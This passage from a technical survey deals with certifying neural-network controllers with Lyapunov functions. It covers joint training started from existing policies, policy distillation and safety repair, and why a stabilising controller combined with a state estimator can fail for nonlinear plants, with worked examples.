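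A policy that swings up and then balances can be stable, so the small regions certified for weak motors result from the certificate, the verifier or the training method rather than from stability itself. Li and colleagues attribute many small regions to the training method, because earlier work usually fixed the training box in advance and sampled it poorly. A certified region can also be smaller than the region where the controller works. In simulation, the pendulum controller that Dai and colleagues trained converged from states outside its certified region, including some outside the box they had verified, but an operator who needs a proof still cannot use those states.

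### Why published results are hard to compare

Papers on certification mostly report the size of the region of attraction, while papers on reinforcement learning report reward. Li and colleagues define their goal as making that region as large as possible, with no term for control cost. Gill and Constantinescu compare training rewards over ten random seeds on a standard pendulum that sometimes needs a swing-up. Han and colleagues point out that total reward cannot show whether a system is stable, and that a stable system may not have the best reward. They therefore plot trajectories for their cart-pole controllers instead of comparing rewards.

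Even papers that study the same plant often set different input limits. *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search* (2024) limits the pendulum's motor torque to 10, and *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) limits it to 20. The two papers also train on boxes of different sizes. A larger certified region may therefore reflect a stronger motor or a larger box rather than a better method.

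A direct comparison would use one plant, one cost and one set of input limits, with the same starting states for every controller. The weak pendulum is a good candidate because it has only two state variables. Dynamic programming on a fine grid could approximate the lowest possible cost, which would show how far each training run falls short. Researchers could then train four kinds of controller:

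1. a network trained only on the cost
2. a network from a broad family that guarantees stability
3. a network trained on the cost together with a chosen form of V, checked only by searching for counterexamples
4. the same kind of network, with the further requirement that a verifier must finish the proof within a time limit

The differences in control cost between successive controllers would estimate the three performance losses. Each test would have to run long enough to reveal slow instability, and the researchers would need several random seeds to separate these losses from chance variation in training. They would also have to report settling time, computing time, the certified region and the region where the controller works in simulation. Comparing costs only from starting states that all four controllers can handle would prevent a controller from appearing to perform better because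 it covers only the easy states.

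## Starting joint training from an existing policy

A policy that works well but is hard to certify can serve as the starting point for joint training, which changes it until a proof succeeds. The proof then covers only the altered policy, so it matters how much that policy differs from the original. A good starting point also matters because joint training often fails without one.

### Why random starts fail

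Each update to the controller follows the slope of V, and each update to V depends on where the controller sends the state. If both networks start from random weights, errors in each can make the other worse. For example, if the controller makes the scalar plant's state grow by 20% per step, x = 0.5 moves to 0.6. V should have fallen on this step, so gradient descent lowers V at 0.6 and raises it at 0.5. Over many states, these updates make V smaller farther from zero, the opposite of what a Lyapunov function needs. The next controller update then follows V downhill, away from the target. The one-parameter example of joint training avoided this problem only because V stayed fixed at x².

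When joint training starts from a random controller, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them. Building the right shape into the Lyapunov candidate V only partly helps, because the controller can still make the closed loop unstable.

### Imitate, fit, then train both

The usual remedy, which Ledesma Martin and Pauli use, is to train the controller to imitate an LQR, then fit V to the resulting controller, then train both together. The second step is an attempt to certify a fixed policy, but it does not have to succeed, because V only needs a reasonable shape before joint training begins.

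Of the 60 runs (six forms of V, two plants and five random seeds), 59 certified the training region within the 15-minute limit. Both plants have only two state variables.

The first phase could also imitate a policy from reinforcement learning, or skip imitation and load that policy's weights. According to Li et al., the methods of Chang et al., Wu et al. and Yang et al. all rely on carefully tuned initializations from an LQR or from reinforcement learning. They consider this a drawback because counterexample-guided training mostly refines the controller and certificate it starts with, so the certified region tends to stay small, and each new plant needs someone who knows how to initialize training for it.

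### Building a start with Zubov's equation

Li and colleagues therefore train a working controller themselves, in a first stage based on a theorem by the Soviet mathematician Vladimir Zubov. An ordinary Lyapunov function proves that some set lies inside the region of attraction. Zubov's theorem describes a function W that marks the exact edge of that region. For a continuous-time closed loop ẋ = f(x), one such function is

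W(x) = tanh(a ∫ ‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt),

where the integral runs along the whole trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. W is zero at the target, approaches 1 at the edge of the region, and counts as 1 outside it, where the trajectory never settles. Inside the region it satisfies Zubov's equation,

∇W·f = −a(1 − W²)‖x‖ᵖ.

For example, the plant ẋ = x³ + u with the controller u = −x converges to the origin from |x| < 1. At x = 1, x³ and −x cancel, so the state stays there. With a = 1 and p = 2, the integral is −½ ln(1 − x²) and W is x²/(2 − x²), which equals 0.14 at x = 0.5, 0.68 at x = 0.9, and exactly 1 at x = 1.

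The first stage trains a network V, with outputs between 0 and 1, to satisfy this equation. It also trains V on short simulations, much as reinforcement learning trains value functions. The integral over a fraction of a second, plus the value that V implies for the rest, should match V at the start. Training alternates between V and the controller. Each controller update keeps V's weights fixed and makes its output fall faster.

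The choice of training states matters as much as the loss. If they all lie outside the current estimate of the region, the estimate can collapse towards the target, and if they all lie inside, nothing makes it grow. For the cart-pole, random sampling gives a poor mixture because the region fills less than 1% of the final training box. Li and colleagues instead use gradient search to move one batch of states to where V is below a level c just under 1, and another to where V is as close to 1 as possible.

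The training box starts small and grows as training proceeds. Periodically, the program simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region, keeps those that converge, and resizes the box to include the farthest states they reach, plus a margin. For a pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal, the box grew from 1 radian on either side of upright to 27.6 radians. That is more than four full turns, so the same physical position can count several times in the region's area.

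The second stage, counterexample-guided training, searches for states where V fails to fall and its value lies between a low level, just above its value at the target, and the high level c. Only the worst violations stay in the training set. Extra loss terms keep V nearly unchanged at the target and near the edge of the box, which preserves the shape it acquired in the first stage.

### What each stage contributes

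Li and colleagues removed parts of the procedure in turn and recorded how often the result passed three tests. The table gives the success rates for the cart-pole.

| Training on the cart-pole | Simulated trajectories | Gradient search | Formal proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample stage only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Both stages, random sampling in place of Zubov sampling | 0% | 0% | 0% |
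| Both stages in full | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row is the most relevant to someone who already has a policy. After the first stage, the controller works in every simulated run but never passes the stricter tests, which is roughly the situation of a good reinforcement learning policy. The counterexample stage then makes the controller provable every time. But the first stage also trains V, so the experiment does not show whether a working controller alone would be enough. No experiment starts the second stage from an ordinary LQR or reinforcement learning policy.

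They also ran their own method and three earlier ones five times each. The table gives the number of successful runs. The last column applies to the controllers from their own method.

| Plant | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | not run | 4 | 4 | 5 | formal proof |
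| Double integrator | 2 | not run | 3 | 3 | 5 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | formal proof |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | not run | 3 | 2 | 5 | formal proof |
| Path-tracking car, loose limit | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | formal proof |
| Path-tracking car, tight limit | 2 | not run | 5 | 5 | 5 | formal proof |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 5 | not run | 1 | 5 | formal proof |
| PVTOL | 6 | not run | not run | 4 | 5 | gradient search |
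| Planar quadrotor | 6 | not run | 5 | 4 | 5 | gradient search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | not run | not run | not run | 5 | gradient search |
| Three-dimensional quadrotor | 12 | not run | not run | not run | 5 | simulated trajectories |

Wu and colleagues' method succeeded in every run on the three plants it covers, but its regions were much smaller than those from Li and colleagues' method. For the cart-pole, the average volume was 0.02, compared with 306 for Li and colleagues' method.

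Because V is not exactly zero at the target, even the formal proofs show only that every trajectory from the region enters a small set around the target and stays in that set. This is slightly weaker than convergence to the target. In the examples Li and colleagues list, the set takes up less than 0.1% of the region.

The only formal result with six state variables is for the planar quadrotor, whose trajectories stay in the region where V is at most 0.2 if they start there. The proof took 58 hours and does not show that the trajectories converge. With twelve variables, longer gradient searches often found violations even after prolonged counterexample training.

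The second stage also becomes the slower one as plants get larger. It took about 4 minutes for the weaker pendulum, compared with 19 minutes for the first stage, but 3.3 hours for the planar quadrotor, compared with 1.6 hours.

### A start that already performs well

A first stage can also train for performance, which the usual joint training loss ignores. *Accelerating Lyapunov-Stable Neural Control using Fulfillment Priority Logic* (Abdelgawad, El Mabsout and colleagues, 2026) adds such a stage to the method of *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, which solves a mixed-integer program at every training step.

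Training starts from random weights, simulates up to 15 steps at a time and computes two scores between 0 and 1. One is higher when V falls by at least 0.01 per step. The other measures performance on the task, which for the pendulum means staying near upright with little control effort. Training maximises the square root of the product of the two scores, so a high score on one cannot make up for a zero on the other. The original method then repairs any remaining violations.

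Average total training time over five runs fell from 34 minutes to 1 minute 48 seconds for a pendulum, and from 4 minutes to 15 seconds for a vehicle following a path. The final controllers also performed better. The pendulum settled in 13.8 seconds on average instead of 60.6, and used less than a quarter of the control effort. The repair must therefore have preserved most of the performance learned in the first stage, although Abdelgawad and colleagues do not compare the controller before and after the repair.

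Both plants have two state variables, and the controllers have at most seven hidden neurons. The proofs and simulations both use a neural network model of the plant. The original method also produced certified controllers for these plants, so the better starting point saved time and improved performance but was not needed to obtain a proof.

### Changing a reinforcement learning policy to certify it

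Mandal and colleagues first use reinforcement learning to train a policy to dock one spacecraft with another. They then train the controller jointly with a certificate, so the controller they certify differs from the original policy. In each round, they train both until the loss is zero, then run a verifier. If it finds a counterexample, they add it and nearby states to the training data and retrain with a learning rate 50 times lower to avoid overfitting to those points.

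Some of the original policies had to be changed before any certificate could cover them. One of these, a network with two layers of 32 neurons, docked in all 4,000 simulated runs but obeyed the speed limit near the other spacecraft in only 5% of them.

For larger starting regions, the certified system is a series of controllers rather than a single policy. With 12 hours allowed per attempt, a single controller succeeded in all five attempts when each coordinate started within 2 metres of the goal, in two attempts at 3 metres, and in none at 4 metres. Mandal and colleagues then trained up to five controllers in sequence, each of which brings the spacecraft into the region that the previous one covers. This extended the guarantee to 11 metres in as little as 5.7 hours. As before, the guarantee covers reaching the goal safely, but not stability there. They report success rates and computing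 times, but not how far the final controllers differ from the original reinforcement-learning policy.

### Distilling the policy into a simpler one

One can also train a simpler controller to copy the original network and verify the copy, instead of adjusting the network itself. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) copies networks into decision trees, which choose an action through a series of threshold tests. Its algorithm, VIPER, runs the system with the current tree, records what the network would have done in each state, and trains a new tree on all the records so far. It gives the most weight to states where a wrong action would lose the most reward. On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree that played perfectly with 769 nodes, compared with 7,967 for copying without the weighting.

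The copies lost little reward. For a simulated running robot, the tree scored 4,014 and the network 4,189. But a tree can match the network's reward and still behave differently. On a simplified version of Pong, a 31-node tree and the network both earned the maximum reward in 50 test games. A verifier then found a starting position from which the tree could lose and the network did not. Adding one node fixed the fault, and the verifier proved that the new tree never loses.

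Bastani and colleagues also tried to prove stability on the cart-pole. The network and a three-node tree both earned full reward, but neither was stable, because the reward only required the pole to stay up. They therefore discarded the network and trained a tree to copy an LQR-based controller, so no part of the reinforcement learning policy was certified. They certified the new tree for states where all four variables are at most 0.03 in magnitude, using a polynomial approximation of the plant. The proof covers only the single linear formula that the tree applies near the target.

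*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents at once, mainly to make their policies interpretable. *Cocktail* (2021) combines several expert controllers and distills the result into one network, limiting how steeply the network's output can change to make it easier to verify. In its experiments, the distilled network used less control energy than the combination it imitated.

Distillation works better for stability when the teacher is a well-designed controller. *Stability-Aware Imitation Learning from Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicle Lateral Control* (2026) trains six networks to imitate a predictive steering controller, and all six have Lyapunov certificates. The margin by which the Lyapunov condition holds rises from 0.021 for plain imitation to 0.036 for the most elaborate training method. Rescaling a certificate also changes its margin, so the margins rank the six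 networks only if all the certificates share the same scaling.

### What survives of the original policy

The owner of the original policy would want to know how much the new controller's outputs differ from the old ones, how much reward it gains or loses, and from which states it still works. None of these can be inferred from the others. For example, on the scalar plant, u = −0.99x and u = −1.01x differ by only 2% of the state, but the state diverges under the first and converges under the second.

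The usual training loss does not reward preserving the existing policy's behaviour. It stops changing the controller once the certificate conditions are no longer violated, which may keep the result near the starting policy, but nothing ensures this. Adding a term that penalises distance from the old policy would help. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes a line of work that combines imitation and certificate conditions in this way.

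Few papers measure the effect of joint training. Bastani and colleagues compare reward. *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* compares the certified region for a fixed controller with the region after both networks train. Li and colleagues report only the final region, as do Ledesma Martin and Pauli.

The most careful measurements come from work on safety rather than stability. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. Its program, ReachECO, computes boxes that contain every state the closed loop could reach. If a box touches an unsafe state, ReachECO searches backwards in time for the latest point at which different actions would have avoided that state. It then changes the actions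 only in the cells concerned.

The table compares repair methods on a car that must not hit the vehicle ahead. The first three methods also received the set of states from which a crash is unavoidable. All figures are averages over five controllers.

| Method | Certified | Time | Share of policy changed | Mean change in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Fine-tuning, controllers with cells | yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
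| Fine-tuning, ReLU networks | yes | 29 min | 48% | 0.036 |
| ReachECO, without the crash states | yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
| More reinforcement learning, ReLU networks | no | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

Fine-tuning changed much more of the policy than ReachECO did, although for the ReLU networks the average change was no larger. In this case, the safety repair also raised the mean reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

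In another test, a controller for a small vehicle had no failures in 1,000 simulated runs but did not pass verification. Changing 39 cells was enough to make it pass. Kresse and colleagues cannot tell whether those cells contained rare real failures or whether the computed boxes were too large. If the boxes were too large, the repair changed a safe policy only so that it could be verified.

A repair of this kind cannot make an unstable plant converge exactly to its target. On the scalar plant, zero is an equilibrium only if the cell around it applies u = 0, and any other state in that cell then doubles until it leaves. But local changes keep some evidence from earlier runs valid, an advantage that a stability method would do well to copy. If the closed loop is deterministic, any recorded run that never enters a changed cell would go exactly the same way under the repaired policy. After fine-tuning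 that changes 97% of the policy, few if any of the old records would still apply.

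## Why a stable controller and a good state estimator may fail together

Most of the proofs described so far assume the controller receives the whole state. Real sensors often measure only part of it. An encoder on a pendulum, for example, measures the angle but not the angular velocity. Control from such readings is called output feedback. The reading is y = h(x), where h may omit some state variables or combine them.

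The usual remedy is an observer, a program that runs a model of the plant alongside the plant itself. It gives the model the same inputs, compares the model's predicted measurement with the actual one, and uses the difference to correct its state estimate x̂. The controller then applies u = π(x̂), as if the estimate were the true state.

A designer may prove that the controller π stabilises the plant when given the true state x, and separately that the estimation error e = x − x̂ shrinks to zero. These two proofs are enough to show that the complete loop is stable if the plant is linear, but with a nonlinear plant the loop can still diverge.

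### The separation principle

Take a linear plant ẋ = Ax + Bu with the reading y = Cx. The most common observer, according to *Distributed Observer and Controller Design for Linear Systems* (2025), adds a correction proportional to the prediction error:

dx̂/dt = Ax̂ + Bu + L(y − Cx̂),

where the matrix L sets the strength of the correction. Subtracting this from the plant's equation gives

ė = (A − LC)e,

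which contains neither the state nor the input. With the controller u = Kx̂ = K(x − e), the state follows

ẋ = (A + BK)x − BKe.

Stack x and e into one vector. Its matrix M has the blocks A + BK and −BK in the first row, and 0 and A − LC in the second. Because of the zero block, the characteristic polynomial factors:

det(λI − M) = det(λI − A − BK) · det(λI − A + LC).

The eigenvalues of the whole loop are therefore those of the controller's loop, A + BK, together with those of the observer, A − LC. A linear system is stable exactly when all its eigenvalues have negative real parts, so engineers can choose K and L independently, a result called the separation principle. The coupling term −BK affects how far the state swings before it settles, but not whether it converges.

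Khalil and Praly (2013), in *High-gain observers in nonlinear feedback control*, use the example of a double integrator, or frictionless cart, with ẋ₁ = x₂ and ẋ₂ = u, where only the position x₁ is measured. The controller u = −2x₁ − 2x₂ has eigenvalues −1 ± i. An observer with correction gains 3/ε and 2/ε² has eigenvalues −1/ε and −2/ε. The combined loop is stable for every ε > 0.

The proof requires the observer's model to match the plant. If the plant's matrix is A + Δ instead of A, the term Δx appears in the error equation and the zero block is no longer zero. The loop stays stable if Δ is small enough, because eigenvalues change continuously with the matrix, but a larger Δ can destabilise it.

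The name "separation principle" also refers to a stronger result about optimal control. If the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic, the best output-feedback controller for a linear plant is the LQR applied to the estimate from a Kalman filter, the observer with the smallest mean squared error. The stability result doesn't depend on the noise or the cost, and it holds for any K that stabilizes the plant under full state feedback and any L that makes the estimation error converge to zero.

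### A loop that escapes to infinity

Now consider a nonlinear plant with a measured state x and an unmeasured state w:

ẋ = −x + x²(w + u), ẇ = −w.

If the controller knew w, it could apply u = −w. This leaves ẋ = −x, so both states would shrink to zero from every start. An observer for w is just as easy. Let the estimate follow dŵ/dt = −ŵ. The error e = w − ŵ then obeys ė = −e and also vanishes from every start. But when the controller uses the estimate, u = −ŵ, the loop becomes

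ẋ = −x + x²e, ė = −e.

From x = 2 and e = 1.5, the state initially moves away from zero at a rate of −2 + 6 = 4. As x grows, the factor x² rises faster than the error falls.

The substitution z = 1/x makes this exact. Since ż = −ẋ/x², the equation becomes ż = z − e, which is linear. Its solution is

z(t) = (1/x(0) − e(0)/2)·exp(t) + (e(0)/2)·exp(−t).

The state x becomes infinite when z reaches zero. If x(0) is positive, this happens if and only if the first coefficient is negative, which means x(0)e(0) > 2. With p = x(0)e(0), x becomes infinite at time ½ ln(p/(p − 2)). For x(0) = 2 and e(0) = 1.5, p is 3 and the time is ½ ln 3, or about 0.55. By then the error has fallen only from 1.5 to 0.87, so its later decay to zero cannot prevent the escape.

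*Counterexample to a recent result on the stability of nonlinear systems* (Tsiotras, Corless and Rotea, 1996) used the same pair of equations to refute a published claim that a system ẋ = A(x)x is globally stable if all the eigenvalues of A(x) have negative real parts at every x. In these equations, A(x) has rows (−1, x²) and (0, −1), so both eigenvalues are −1 everywhere. The matrix is triangular, like the one in the linear proof, but that proof does not carry over because the coupling between error and state now grows with the state.

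The loop still converges from x(0) = 2 for any initial error below 1, and from x(0) = 100 for any initial error below 0.02. More generally, a smooth loop behaves near its equilibrium like its linear approximation, which is again block-triangular. Separation therefore holds locally if the linear approximations of the controller's loop and of the observer are both stable. The size of the neighbourhood in which it holds must be proved separately.

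In discrete time, a loop with finite updates cannot reach infinity in finite time, but it can still diverge. Teel and Hespanha (2004), in *Examples of GES systems that can be driven to infinity*, study the system

x₁(t+1) = h(x₁x₂)·x₁, x₂(t+1) = d(t),

where h is continuous, never exceeds 2 in size, and has h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 2. Without the disturbance d, both states are zero after two steps, whatever the start. Now start at x₁ = 1000 and x₂ = 0.001, and let d begin at 0.0005 and halve at every step, as an estimation error might. The product x₁x₂ then stays at 1, and x₁ doubles forever. A larger x₁ allows an even smaller disturbance.

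Such a cascade is safe if the driven system is globally Lipschitz, meaning that its motion changes by at most a fixed multiple of any change in the state. Teel and Hespanha recall that such a system stays exponentially stable when an exponentially vanishing signal from a stable system is added to it. Their example is not globally Lipschitz, because when x₁ is large, a tiny change in x₂ changes the next state a great deal.

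### When no observer is good enough

A better observer cannot always rescue the design. Mazenc, Praly and Dayawansa (1994), in *Global stabilization by output feedback*, consider the plant

ẋ₁ = x₂, ẋ₂ = x₂³ + u,

with only x₁ measured. A controller that knows the state can cancel the cubic term and stabilise the plant from every start. The sensor also carries all the information needed, because x₂ is the derivative of x₁. Even so, they prove that no continuous controller with a finite number of internal variables can stabilise this plant from every start using x₁ alone.

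The combination can fail because the velocity can become infinite while the measured position hardly changes. With no input and an initial velocity v > 0, the velocity becomes infinite at time 1/(2v²), but the position moves by only 1/v. At v = 10, that is 0.005 time units and a distance of 0.1. A continuous controller's output stays bounded for a short time while its readings stay in a small range, so it cannot prevent this if the initial velocity is high enough. If the velocity term is squared instead of cubed, the position goes to infinity along with the velocity, and Mazenc and colleagues give an explicit output-feedback controller for that plant that works from every initial state.

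The negative result for the cubic plant rules out a single controller that works from every starting state. A slightly weaker goal is semiglobal stabilisation, which requires only that each bounded set of starting states has a controller that works from every state in the set. *Global stabilizability and observability imply semi-global stabilizability by output feedback* (Teel and Praly, 1994) proves that this is possible whenever a smooth controller with full measurement stabilises the plant globally and the state is a smooth function of finitely many derivatives of the reading and the input. The cubic plant meets both conditions, so it can be stabilised semiglobally. Teel and Praly call the practical interest of their controller unclear because it relies on a high-gain observer.

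### High-gain observers, peaking and saturation

A high-gain observer, such as the cart's observer with a small ε, corrects its estimate strongly. This makes it fast, but its estimates can first become far too large, which is called peaking. Suppose the cart starts at rest at x₁ = 1, the observer starts from zero, and ε is 0.01. The velocity estimate then reaches about 50 and the input about −100. This input gives the cart a velocity of about −2 almost at once, whereas with full measurement its speed would never exceed 0.65. Reducing ε further does not help, because the peak becomes shorter but proportionally higher.

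Khalil and Praly remedy this by clipping the input, here to the range from −4 to 4. Clipping limits the height of the peak, so a briefer peak does less damage. In their simulations, the clipped loop approaches the trajectory obtained with full measurement as ε shrinks, while the unclipped loop does not.

For a nonlinear plant, peaking can destroy stability. In the earlier example, ẋ = −x + x²e, with an initial error of 1.5, if a faster observer only made the error fall k times as fast, the loop would converge from any x(0) below (1 + k)/1.5. If the error also first jumps by a factor of k, so that e(t) = 1.5k·exp(−kt), the limit becomes (1 + 1/k)/1.5, which falls as the observer gets faster. The last column of the table assumes that w lies between −1 and 1 and that the controller clips its estimate to this range, so the error it acts on never exceeds 2.

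| Observer speed k | Limit on x(0), no peak | With peak | With peak and clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 7.3 | 0.73 | at least 1.9 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.67 | at least 9.6 |

Atassi and Khalil (1999) turned this remedy into a general theorem in *A separation principle for the stabilization of a class of nonlinear systems*. If the controller's output stays bounded for every state estimate, a sufficiently fast high-gain observer recovers the stability, region of attraction and trajectories of the loop with full measurement. The linear separation principle does not guarantee trajectory recovery, because eigenvalues alone do not determine the trajectory. *A Separation Principle for the Control of a Class of Nonlinear Systems* (Atassi and Khalil, 2001) extended the result to controllers that bring the state to a set instead of a point. The recovered region can be any closed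 and bounded subset of the original region of attraction. A designer could therefore certify a clipped controller with full measurement, then add a fast enough observer and keep almost the whole region.

The theorem applies to plants built around chains of integrators, in which the observer estimates successive derivatives of the readings. It shows only that a fast enough observer exists, and noise limits how fast the observer can be. Khalil and Praly bound the eventual error by c₁ε + c₂μ/ε, where μ is the largest size of the noise. The best ε and the resulting bound are both proportional to √μ, so reducing the noise to a quarter only halves the bound.

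### Certificates that do combine

Instead of speeding up the observer, a designer can make the controller tolerate its errors. The standard measure of this tolerance is input-to-state stability (ISS), which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989. Mironchenko (2024), in *Input-to-state stability meets small-gain theory*, defines it by a bound that, with the estimation error as the input, reads

‖x(t)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, t) + γ(largest ‖e‖ so far).

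The first term fades with time. The second grows with the size of the error and is zero when the error is zero. A Lyapunov function V can prove the property if it satisfies V̇ ≤ −α(V) + ξ(‖e‖), where α and ξ are increasing functions that are zero at zero. V can then rise only while ξ(‖e‖) is larger than α(V).

If the controller's loop is input-to-state stable (ISS) with respect to the estimation error, and that error goes to zero whatever the plant does, the combined loop converges from every initial condition. Once the error stays below some small level ε, the ISS bound can be applied from that time on, so the state ends up within γ(ε) of the equilibrium, where γ is the ISS gain. This holds for every ε > 0, and γ(ε) goes to zero with ε, so the state converges to the equilibrium.

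The controller u = −ŵ fails this test because a constant error of 1 makes x diverge to infinity from any start above x = 1. Adding a −x term, so that u = −ŵ − x, fixes this. The loop becomes ẋ = −x + x²e − x³, and the cubic term is at least as large as the error term whenever |x| is at least |e|. So x² falls at least as fast as it would under ẋ = −x until |x| is below |e|. Both controllers are globally stable when w is fully known, so a certificate for that case does not show that only the second tolerates an observer's errors.

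On a bounded region, the observer's certificate must also guarantee that the estimation error stays below the level at which the state could leave the region certified by the controller's V. For the original loop ẋ = −x + x²e and V = x², the state cannot leave the region |x| < r while |e| < 1/r. The true limit on the initial error is twice as large, 2/r. The proof gives the smaller bound because it also covers errors that never shrink. Praly and Arcak (2004) derive a condition for combining a controller with an observer without treating the error as an outside disturbance.

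The analysis is harder if the estimation error also depends on the state, as it does when the observer's model is wrong. Suppose the plant is ẋ = x + u with u = −3x̂, so that ẋ = −2x + 3e, and the observer's error follows ė = −3e + δx, where δ is the model's mistake. If the error stays within E, the state eventually stays within 1.5E, and if the state stays within X, the error eventually stays within |δ|X/3. Applying both bounds in turn multiplies the original bound by |δ|/2. If this factor is below 1, which is a small-gain condition, repeating the process shrinks the bounds to zero and the loop is stable.

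Here the small-gain condition requires |δ| < 2, although the eigenvalues show that the loop is stable for every δ below 2, including large negative values. The condition depends only on the magnitude of δ, so it doesn't account for feedback whose sign helps stabilize the loop. Barbara and colleagues likewise describe small-gain guarantees for a learned network added to a base controller as generally conservative.

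*A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues, 2026) proves that separate designs can be combined under different conditions. The controller's loop and the observer must both be contracting, meaning that any two trajectories approach each other exponentially. The observer must contract at a fixed rate whatever inputs and readings it receives, and its model must match the plant. The slopes of the controller's response to the state and the plant's response to the input must both be bounded. The combined loop is then globally exponentially stable, and the deviation due to the initial estimation error is at most proportional to the product of the two slope bounds. The plant with x² violates the last condition because its sensitivity to the input is x², which has no upper limit. *Output-Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems using Control Contraction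 Metrics and Convex Optimization* (2014) had already proved separation for plants that satisfy stronger forms of stabilisability and detectability. *Controller Design for Structured State-space Models via Contraction Theory* (2026) proves it for a type of sequence model that can represent a plant.

### Learned controllers and observers

Training alone does not guarantee any of these conditions. A network that estimates the state from camera images may keep some error even when nothing moves, in which case its estimate does not converge to the true state. With a constant estimation error e = 0.1, the state of the loop ẋ = −x + x²e diverges from every initial value above 10. An ISS controller would keep the state bounded, but in general it could guarantee convergence only to a neighbourhood of the target.

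*Integral Action in Output Feedback for multi-input multi-output nonlinear systems* (2015) points out that the nonlinear separation principle requires an observer whose convergence can be made arbitrarily fast. A high-gain observer can be sped up by adjusting its parameter ε, but a trained neural observer usually has no such parameter, and lowering its training loss does not necessarily make it converge faster.

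Steep policies amplify any remaining estimation error. If a bang-bang policy switches from +1 to −1 as the state changes by 0.02, its slope has magnitude 100, and an estimation error of 0.005 can change the input by 0.5. The policy may have a valid certificate that assumes the full state is measured and still tolerate almost no estimation error.

The observer's accuracy can also depend on which controller collected its training data. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2022) warn in *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* that training depends heavily on how the data sample the state. An observer trained while an old controller held a pendulum within 10 degrees of upright may be accurate there and poor during a swing-up. A new controller that drives the system into other states then increases the error, which can push the state still farther from the training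 data. A small-gain condition has to rule out this circular dependence, but the observer's error on the old data is weak evidence of its error elsewhere.

Stability is easier to guarantee for linear plants with a known model. Chen and colleagues replace the fixed correction L(y − Cx̂) with a neural network and use matrix inequalities to prove that the estimate converges from every start, so the guarantee does not depend on the training data. As with the fixed correction, the error equation contains neither the state nor the input. They give a similar condition for a neural controller that acts on the estimate. Teel and Hespanha recall a condition that also applies to linear plants, because standard networks are globally Lipschitz. Under this condition, a neural policy that is globally exponentially stable with full measurement remains stable with such an observer. Where input limits rule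 out global stability, the designer again has to prove how much estimation error the certified region can tolerate. For nonlinear plants, Yang and colleagues train the controller and observer with a single Lyapunov function of both the state and the estimation error, which avoids combining two proofs.

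## Training controller, state estimator and Lyapunov function together

A Lyapunov function that depends on both the state and the estimation error can prove convergence for larger initial errors than separate proofs for the controller and the error. Consider the closed loop ẋ = −x + x²e, ė = −e, where x is the state and e is the estimation error. Starting at x = 2, it converges for any initial error below 1, but separate proofs cover only errors below 0.5. The joint function V(x, e) = x² + 6.75e² covers errors up to about 0.77. Its rate of change is −2V + 2x³e, and 2x³e is never more than V²/4, so V falls wherever it lies between 0 and 8. The state can still grow for a while without raising V, because the error term in V shrinks.

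### The construction

Yang and colleagues train such a function together with a neural controller and a neural observer. The observer is

x̂(t+1) = f(x̂(t), u(t)) + φₒ(x̂(t), y(t) − h(x̂(t))) − φₒ(x̂(t), 0),

where f is the model of the plant, h gives the sensor reading for each state, and φₒ is a network. The network takes the place of the fixed matrix L in a linear observer, often called a Luenberger observer, so the correction can also depend on the estimate and need not be proportional to the error.

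The last term ensures that a perfect estimate stays perfect. If x̂ = x, the predicted reading equals the actual one, the two network terms cancel, and the model moves x̂ exactly as the plant moves x. This holds for any weights. The controller keeps the correction it has with full measurement:

u = clip(φ(x̂, y) − φ(x\*, h(x\*)) + u\*).

The combined system therefore has an equilibrium at the target with zero error even before training, but training still has to make it stable. (The error equation printed in the paper subtracts the current state where it should subtract the next one. This must be a misprint, because it would turn a perfect estimate into a wrong one a step later.)

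The controller receives the raw reading y as well as the estimate. Yang and colleagues argue that in a nonlinear loop, several true states can correspond to the same estimate, and that the reading helps the controller tell them apart. The reading is also newer, because the estimate at time t uses readings only up to time t − 1. If the estimate is that a pendulum is upright but the encoder reads 5 degrees, the controller can react immediately.

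The Lyapunov function takes the state x and the estimation error e = x − x̂ as a single vector, which doubles the number of variables. The conditions are the same as with full measurement. For a nonlinear plant, the change in the error depends on f(x, u) − f(x̂, u), and therefore on both x and e, so the verifier has to check every pair (x, e). For a plant with four state variables, halving the box along every axis gives 256 pieces instead of 16.

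### Keeping the observer from diverging

With only the Lyapunov loss and the term that enlarges the region, training easily diverged and the observer became unstable. Yang and colleagues therefore added a prediction loss,

Σ ‖x̂(t+1) − x(t+1)‖,

summed over random pairs of state and error in the box. They do not explain why the Lyapunov loss was not enough. One likely reason is that training can remove violations by dropping states with a large error from the certified region, which does not improve the observer. The prediction loss applies throughout the box.

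The prediction loss alone would not be enough either. When the sensor measures only a pendulum's angle, an error in the velocity estimate does not affect the current reading. If the random training pairs have independent errors in angle and velocity, the observer with the lowest prediction loss corrects the angle estimate but not the velocity estimate, whose error then shrinks only through friction. To make V fall faster than that, the observer must estimate velocity from successive errors in the predicted angle.

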